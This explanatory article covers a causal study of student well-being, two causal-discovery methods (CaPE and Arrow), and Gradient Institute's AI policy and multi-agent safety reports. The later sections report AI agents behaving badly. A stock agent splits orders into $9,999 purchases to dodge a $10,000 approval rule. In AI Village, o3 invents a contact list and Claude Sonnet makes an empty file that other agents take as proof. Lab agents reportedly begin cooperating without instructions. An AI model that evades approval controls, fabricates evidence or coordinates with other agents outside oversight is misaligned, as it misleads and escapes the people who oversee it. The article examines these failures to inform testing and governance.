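The other two straight-line models agreed on which effects were significant. Anxiety and positive feelings did not significantly predict either score on their own.

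To get an effect from a model with no single coefficient for well-being, the team used partial dependence. The analyst sets every student's well-being to the same value t, leaves the controls as they are, and averages the model's predictions:

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ, t)

Repeating this for many values of t traces a curve. The curves were nearly straight, so there was no sign of a threshold below which low well-being becomes especially harmful. The Institute later released *Causal Inspection*, software for making such plots. Its README divides a causal analysis into three steps: draw a causal graph and check that the data can identify the effect, fit a model, then intervene on the model. The software mainly handles the third step.

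Cárdenas and colleagues reported that a rise of one standard deviation in well-being improves numeracy by about 5 per cent. This is a percentage of the average gain between grades 7 and 9, which is 42.52 points, not of a student's score. The effect is about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, or 0.4 per cent of the score for a student who scores 550. The models' typical error in predicting a student's numeracy score was about 39 points. A small average effect could still matter across a whole school system, but it is little help in predicting how any one student will do.

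The team examined eight effects, one for each combination of four treatments and two tests, so one or two p-values can easily fall below .05 by chance. A strict correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about .006. Depression and numeracy meet that threshold in the two-stage model, but the headline result for the well-being index does not. The team also calculated the standard errors as if students were independent. Students at the same school share teachers and much else, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

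### Does machine learning provide assurance of causation?

Cárdenas and colleagues wrote that the use of machine learning "provides assurance" that students' results really do depend on their well-being. That causal claim is too strong, because a flexible model can adjust more thoroughly for the factors in the dataset but can't adjust for any others.

The grade 7 score is important here because it reflects much of a student's ability and home advantages, measured or not. It can't reflect what happened in the year or more between that test and the survey. A parent's illness or bullying during that time could lower both mood and marks. A student could also fall behind in maths in grade 8 and become unhappy as a result, in which case the causation would run partly from marks to mood.

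The formula from the teacher example gives an idea of how strong a missing factor would have to be to account for the entire estimate. Suppose that, after allowing for the existing controls, the factor is 0.2 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of well-being, and each standard deviation of the factor raises numeracy by 0.17 standard deviations. Leaving it out would add 0.2 × 0.17 = .034, as much as the entire estimate. A single factor that strong may be unlikely once the grade 7 score is in the model, but several weaker ones could together have the same effect.

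The agreement between models doesn't help with this, because all five had the same controls and would share the bias. The agreement does make it less likely that the result comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

Cárdenas and colleagues said that their results depend on the causal relationships they assumed, but they did not list unmeasured confounders among the limitations at the end of the paper. The limitations they listed were that seven to eight months is too short to reveal long-term effects, that nobody had thoroughly studied these methods on data that mix school-level and student-level factors, and that a standardised test covers only one part of what students learn. They added that the link between test scores and job prospects also needs careful examination, and that they would need a larger sample to say with confidence that depression is the main driver.

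Only half of the 7,887 students with any NAPLAN score in those years had matching survey answers. If unhappy students with falling marks were less likely to fill in the survey, the estimate could also be biased, whichever model was used.

### When the causal graph is unknown

In the school study, the researchers drew the causal graph themselves. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show what causes what, with no loops. Causal discovery tries to infer the graph from data, but different graphs can fit the same data equally well. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are correlated, but unrelated among cases with the same B. The same is true if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both A and C. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on A, B and C can distinguish these three graphs. Steinberg writes that most existing methods assume the data can identify the true graph,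 but that this assumption rarely holds cleanly in practice. He worked on two different responses to the problem in 2026.

One way to narrow down the possible causal graphs is to ask an expert. In *Causal Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) presented CaPE, a method that chooses which questions are worth asking. It starts with a few hundred equally weighted candidate graphs from any existing discovery method. Each question is about one pair of variables, and the expert can answer that the first directly causes the second, the second directly causes the first, or neither. CaPE then multiplies each graph's weight by the probability of that answer if the graph were true, and rescales the weights. The probability is never 0 or 1, so a mistaken answer doesn't eliminate the right graph. When a few graphs hold most of the weight, CaPE copies them and tries small random edits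 to restore variety.

To pick a question, CaPE calculates how much the answer should reveal about the graph:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each graph's prediction)

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction. Suppose two graphs have equal weight, and one gives a 90 per cent chance that the expert will say A causes B, while the other gives a 90 per cent chance of the reverse. The average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit. Each graph's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the expert says that A causes B, the weights move from 50–50 to 90–10 in favour of the first graph. If both graphs predict a 50–50 answer for another pair of variables, the expert's reply is just as uncertain, but the gain is zero because the reply can't favour either graph. Asking about whatever is most uncertain could waste questions on pairs like this.

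Bonilla and colleagues tested CaPE on a standard dataset of 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells, using 853 measurements and a reference graph with 17 arrows. After 40 questions, the graph had about 14 fewer errors. Almost any sensible way of asking 40 questions would improve the result, because 11 proteins make only 55 pairs and the "expert" was a program that drew its answers, with some noise, from the reference graph used for scoring. It is more informative that CaPE beat three other ways of choosing questions: random choice, a simple uncertainty rule and a fixed list drawn up in advance.

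On data for 50 genes, all methods got slightly worse after the first few answers. The fixed list was competitive early on, but CaPE was clearly ahead from about 100 questions onward. CaPE also matched or beat the alternatives in several tests where the simulated expert was biased or much noisier than CaPE assumed.

These tests did not involve human experts, who may share the same wrong theory or be confidently mistaken about a whole group of links. Bonilla and colleagues list correlated and badly calibrated judgments as problems for future work. Their proof that CaPE converges on the right graph assumes that the expert favours the correct answer on every pair and answers questions about each ambiguous pair infinitely often. Even then, the proof doesn't rule out some graphs that can't be distinguished using the data.

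### A pretrained model for causal graphs

The other response is to learn from simulated examples. In *Arrow* (2026), Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, again including Steinberg, trained a neural network on more than 100 million synthetic datasets for which they knew the true graph. Given a new table of data, Arrow outputs a graph in a fraction of a second without further training.

It does this by splitting the problem in two. For each pair of variables j and k, the network estimates the probability νⱼₖ of a direct link in either direction. It also gives each variable a score s, with higher scores for variables that come earlier in the causal order. The probability of an arrow from j to k is then

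P(j → k) = νⱼₖ · σ(sⱼ − sₖ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With a link probability of 0.8 and a score difference of 1, the arrow from j to k has a probability of about 0.58 and the reverse arrow about 0.22. During training, these probabilities are compared with the true arrows. To draw the final graph, Arrow keeps every link with a probability above 0.5 and points it from the higher score to the lower. Loops are impossible, because following the arrows always leads to lower scores.

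Thompson and colleagues measured errors by counting the arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph, then dividing by the count for a blank graph. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than a blank graph. The first four rows of the table use simulated data from published networks, and the last uses real measurements of the 11 proteins.

| Dataset | Variables | Arrow | Best of five rivals |
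| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECOLI70 | 46 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| MAGIC-NIAB | 44 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MAGIC-IRRI | 64 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| ARTH150 | 107 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Proteins (real data) | 11 | 1.06 | 1.09 |

Arrow had the lowest error every time, and on the simulated networks it took about a hundredth of a second, while some rivals took several seconds or more. But on the real data, every method produced a graph that needed more corrections than a blank one. Thompson and colleagues present the protein result as evidence that Arrow's advantage can carry over to real biology. The result does support the ranking, though Arrow's lead is small. Even so, a graph less accurate than a blank one is a poor basis for a decision. The reference graph is also not fully settled, since this team scored against a version with 20 arrows and the CaPE experiment used one with 17.

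Arrow wasn't always the most accurate on other synthetic benchmarks either. On one, its error was 0.45, compared with 0.31 for a rival method called SEA, but SEA took more than five seconds per dataset while Arrow took 0.03 seconds.

The survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Arrow outputs a single graph instead of a distribution over possible graphs. Someone who sees only that graph can't tell which links were uncertain. Arrow calculates probabilities before it produces the graph, so an analyst could in principle sample graphs from them and use CaPE to question an expert about the uncertain links.

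For policy work, the more serious limit is that CaPE and Arrow both assume there are no hidden confounders. Thompson and colleagues warn that Arrow may do worse when this assumption fails, and that a graph without loops isn't necessarily correct. They recommend using its output alongside expert knowledge. *FoundCause* (2026), a model released a month after Arrow, is designed for data with hidden confounders. Neither CaPE nor Arrow could have ruled out missing factors, which are a concern in the school study.

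Steinberg is still working on well-being. CSIRO lists an ACT Government grant for 2025–2026, "Causal discovery on linked datasets for improving wellbeing", and an Australian Research Council Linkage grant for 2026–2029, "Student wellbeing: Identifying key supports and high-impact school practices". Linked datasets, which join records about the same people from different sources, could include some confounders that a school survey misses, such as a student's health or a change in family circumstances.

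## Gradient Institute's work on AI governance and safety

People other than Steinberg wrote Gradient Institute's main policy submissions and safety reports. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and Tiberio Caetano wrote its 2020 submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission. Caetano and Lachlan McCalman, another co-founder, led the writing of *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a submission to the federal government. Weatherall, Chris Dolman, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Bill Simpson-Young, the Institute's chief executive, contributed to it. Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Caetano wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), and Dustin Venini joined them for a sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). Reid and O'Callaghan had earlier written the January 2020 fairness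 paper with Steinberg. The Institute released its practical tools of 2021 and 2022 under its own name, while Steinberg was still there.

### Tools for setting a system's objectives

The tools address a problem that the Institute described in a 2019 white paper, summarised in its *Articles*. An AI system works only from the objectives, data and constraints that its designers and operators give it. A loan officer with a sales target knows not to lend to people who obviously can't repay, but someone has to build that limit into an automated lender.

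The Veritas initiative of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, aimed to help financial firms check whether their AI systems were fair. The Institute worked with the Authority and industry partners on a method for assessing fairness. The first phase, which ended in January 2021, covered credit scoring and customer marketing. An unfair credit model denies credit to people who would have repaid it, while an unfair marketing model may withhold a useful offer from one group or push a harmful one on another. Measures like those Steinberg developed can show the size of a gap between groups, but people still have to decide which gaps matter.

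The AI Impact Control Panel, which the Institute released with the Minderoo Foundation in March 2022, is software that helps decision-makers who are not machine learning experts balance and constrain a system's objectives. Suppose a lender has three versions of a credit model and compares the gap between women and men in the share of good borrowers each version wrongly refuses.

| Version | Yearly profit | Gap |
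| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $10.0 million | 6 points |
| B | $9.4 million | 1 point |
| C | $8.0 million | 0 points |

A manager who won't accept a gap above 2 points has ruled out A. If she would give up $500,000 of profit to close the gap by one point, she should choose B, because moving to C would cost $1.4 million. The limit and the amount of profit she would give up are her value judgments, and software can calculate the rest. But no calculation will protect people from a harm that nobody thought to list as an objective. The report on de-risking automated decisions, released on the same day, gave broader guidance on AI governance and risk management.

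Companies make some choices even earlier, such as which data to use. In a 2020 paper on insurance pricing, Dolman, Seth Lazar, Dimitri Semenovich and Caetano argued that an insurer can have good reasons to reject a rating factor even if it is lawful and helps predict claims.

### Submissions to Australian consultations

In May 2020, Weatherall and Caetano made a submission responding to *Human Rights and Technology*, a discussion paper by the Human Rights Commission. The Institute and the Commission later wrote a technical paper with two consumer organisations and Data61. Caetano and Simpson-Young discussed the paper in a January 2021 article for general readers about preventing AI from deepening social inequality.

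In June 2023 the federal government asked whether Australia had the right governance arrangements for AI. Its discussion paper outlined a scheme that would sort AI systems into risk tiers, with a preset list of controls for each tier. McCalman and colleagues argued that this would work badly because risk has more than one dimension. A system can be likely to discriminate unfairly but unlikely to spread misinformation, and a control that helps with one may do nothing about the other. They added that developers could avoid the rules by changing a product until it no longer met the legal definition of AI. They recommended applying existing laws on matters such as privacy, discrimination and consumer protection, and updating them where AI creates new risks, with a central body of experts to help regulators.

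McCalman and colleagues made an exception for frontier models, highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The risks of a number-plate reader stay within one application, but a frontier model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, before anyone has chosen an application. Its developers can't predict these abilities, and testing may not find them. McCalman and colleagues therefore wanted developers to show that a model poses no danger to the public before releasing it, as drug companies must do with medicines. They also urged Australia to invest in safety standards and lead international coordination, for example by sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution.

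This is a better argument for regulating development than for the test they proposed. Nobody can show that a model has no dangerous abilities without a sure way to find them all. A workable rule has to specify how much evidence is enough and how much risk is acceptable, which they left to future standards.

In May 2023, Caetano urged regulators to pay attention to anyone using vast amounts of computing power for machine learning, to stop "bad actors" from creating harmful systems. The July submission gives the technical reason for focusing on computing power, which is that new abilities emerged as developers used more of it in training.

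The main objection to monitoring computing power is that it measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. McCalman and colleagues thought that an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 almost certainly counted as a frontier model. Gradient Institute (2023) wrote in its recommendations for that year's AI Safety Summit that the public version did not. Both versions came from the same training run, so computing power can't distinguish them. In 2026 Reid and colleagues attributed much of the skill of current agents to targeted training in planning and tool use, so a fixed threshold could also miss a smaller but better-trained model. Monitoring is easier to defend as a way of deciding which projects to inspect. Even then, compliance costs could favour the largest companies, and Gradient Institute warned in its 2023 submission against regulation that entrenched them.

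The Australian Government replied in early 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It promised a voluntary safety standard, work on voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and an expert group to advise on further guardrails. Simpson-Young joined the group. In September 2024 the government released the voluntary standard and proposed ten mandatory guardrails for "high risk AI", as described in Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024). The Institute contributed to both the standard and the guardrails paper, and planned its own submission on the guardrails. Some of the criticism of the 2023 tiers could also apply to a single high-risk category, depending on how closely each guardrail fits the harm in question.

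Another government body, the Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, soon argued for less regulation. In August 2025 it recommended that governments rely on existing laws and introduce technology-specific rules only "as a last resort", according to Pollock (2025) in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. The Institute had recommended something similar for ordinary applications. In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook*, Gradient Institute (2025) accepted that the approach could work for some forms of AI, but objected to extending it to advanced AI because such systems are general-purpose and nobody knows how their abilities will develop.

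The government has since offered advice and research. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued guidance on adopting AI in October 2025. In August 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute released its first publication, the sequel on AI agents, which the department had commissioned from Gradient Institute. The report identifies gaps that companies and voluntary standards can't close but makes no policy recommendations.

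### How safe agents can form an unsafe system

The same department funded the 2025 report, the Institute's most detailed work on safety. It deals with LLM agents, large language models connected to software that lets them use tools, keep records and take a series of actions towards a goal. Reid and colleagues considered only "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. This excludes rival companies and hostile outsiders, so the failures they describe arise even when all the agents nominally serve the same organisation.

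Gradient Institute's central claim about systems of AI agents is that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. Someone who tests an agent alone chooses its inputs, but in a working system many of the inputs come from other agents, and the agent's behaviour depends on everything they have exchanged so far.

In one example invented by Reid and colleagues, a retailer uses two agents. The first must keep products in stock, and the second must limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, so the stock agent marks them all "critical". The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products. The researchers call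 this problem mixed motive dynamics, and it would be hard to find by testing either agent alone.

Agents can also fail to anticipate one another's actions, which the report calls deficient theory of mind. For example, a sales agent predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand for retro game consoles. An inventory agent places huge orders, assuming that prices will stay the same, while a pricing agent raises them by 250 per cent. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive.

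Other failures begin with an ordinary mistake. In a cascading reliability failure, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the agents that buy materials, schedule the factory and book trucks all plan for ten times the real demand. In a communication failure, an agent may misread a correct message. For example, a power-grid agent reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A public communications agent then tells residents they can use power normally, and the surge in demand causes another blackout.

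Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites experiments suggesting that both problems are real. Cemri and colleagues found that about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, including agents that withheld information or did not ask for clarification. Better communication would therefore not prevent most of the failures in their study. Barrak studied a chain of three agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so a critic at the end of the chain is weak protection.

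### When agreement is misleading

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that having several agents check the same work and vote can correct individual errors, but only if the agents make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of frauds, all three will miss the same fraud 0.1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they miss exactly the same frauds. The report calls this problem monoculture collapse. In its example, five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all overlook a new scheme, and their agreement makes the system look confident.

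Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three wrong answers that were equally likely to be chosen, two wrong models would match by chance about a third of the time.

Discussion can make matters worse through conformity bias. In the report's example, one agent on a strategy panel argues confidently for a social media campaign, and the others agree without properly considering trade shows or business partnerships. Weng and colleagues found substantial conformity in a range of leading models, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was strongly related to an agent's confidence in its first answer. Such experiments typically give a model a factual question and made-up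 answers from its peers. Reid and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently in real work, where the stakes are higher and often no answer is clearly correct.

AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, provides a more natural case. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the failure. This was a single incident involving models from 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to invent a list or more willing to accept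 a correction.

### Testing in stages

To find such problems before they do much damage, Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing:

1. Simulations put the agents in simplified scenarios.
2. Sandboxed tests add realistic constraints but keep the system isolated from the world.
3. A pilot uses the system for real work on a small scale, with extra human supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known and unknown failures.

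A company should move to the next stage only when it has enough evidence of safety from the current one. In the supply chain example, testers would first give the forecasting agent charts in many styles and number formats. In a sandbox, they would insert the 105K error and add up the cost of the resulting materials, overtime and shipping. They would then time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to its source. For the console retailer, testers would ask each agent to predict what the others will do next, and would compare the predictions with what happened.

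Each stage can mislead. The extra supervision in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. A simulation is simpler than the real world, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate p by a safety factor n:

estimated failure rate in deployment = p × n

If the simulated failure rate p is 1 per cent and the safety factor n is 5, the company should plan for failures in 5 per cent of cases. The report gives no method for choosing n beyond using a larger number when the simulation is less trustworthy. The formula also doesn't work when failures are too rare to appear in the simulation, because p is then zero and so is the result. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true rate in the simulation could still be about 1 per cent. Reid and colleagues warn against treating the absence of observed failures as proof of safety, and recommend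 provoking failures with broken tools, contradictory goals or a malfunctioning agent.

They also advise organisations to control what agents can do instead of trying to perfect the agents' reasoning, for example by requiring human approval for money transfers. This is sensible, but their retail example shows how such controls can fail. The stock agent got around the $10,000 approval rule by placing orders that were each allowed. A better rule would limit total spending over a period.

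The report covers how to identify and analyse failures, but not how to judge whether a risk is acceptable or how to treat it in a particular organisation. It focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones, because Reid and colleagues thought that unreliability caused most of the risk to organisations in 2025. They acknowledged that there was little data on real failures and that companies had reasons not to publicise them. The six failure modes are a useful checklist, but companies therefore can't use the report to work out which of them is most likely.

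### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

The 2026 sequel extends the analysis beyond a single organisation. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers according to the rules that bind all the agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | One organisation | An IT help desk that sorts and resolves staff requests |
| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform | Pricing agents in an online marketplace |
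| Open | No central authority | Agents that meet unknown agents on the internet |

They also consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups about current practice. As of mid-2026, few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools that assign parts of a task to additional agents. Customer service systems often ran only one agent at a time, which passed the whole conversation to the next. The 2025 report was therefore mostly preparation for systems that companies had not yet built.

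But a company can enter a higher tier unintentionally. If a customer sends an AI agent to deal with the company's service agent, the company no longer controls every agent in the system. Mixed motives also become more important at that point. The 2025 report listed them among the dangers within a single organisation, while the sequel introduces them in the federated tier. The sequel counts a division or team that governs its own agents as an "organisation", so the retailer's two agents could still belong in that tier.

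The sequel focuses more on remedies. One of the most useful is to replace free-form messages between agents with structured forms. In its example, an employee asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have made the agent ask for those details. Forms are less helpful when two organisations use the same field name to mean different things, so the organisations would also need to agree on definitions.

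Human oversight needs testing too, because agents can produce more decisions than people can properly review. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the requests for approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. Within one organisation, managers can order such a test and shut down any agent that misbehaves. Across organisations, they depend on contracts and shared infrastructure, both of which may be missing on the open internet.

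In an explainer listed in its *Research & Publications*, Gradient Institute describes agents in training and testing at leading AI labs in 2026 that were each supposed to work alone, but found one another and began to cooperate without explicit instructions. A company that counts only the agents it has deliberately connected may not realise that it is running a multi-agent system.
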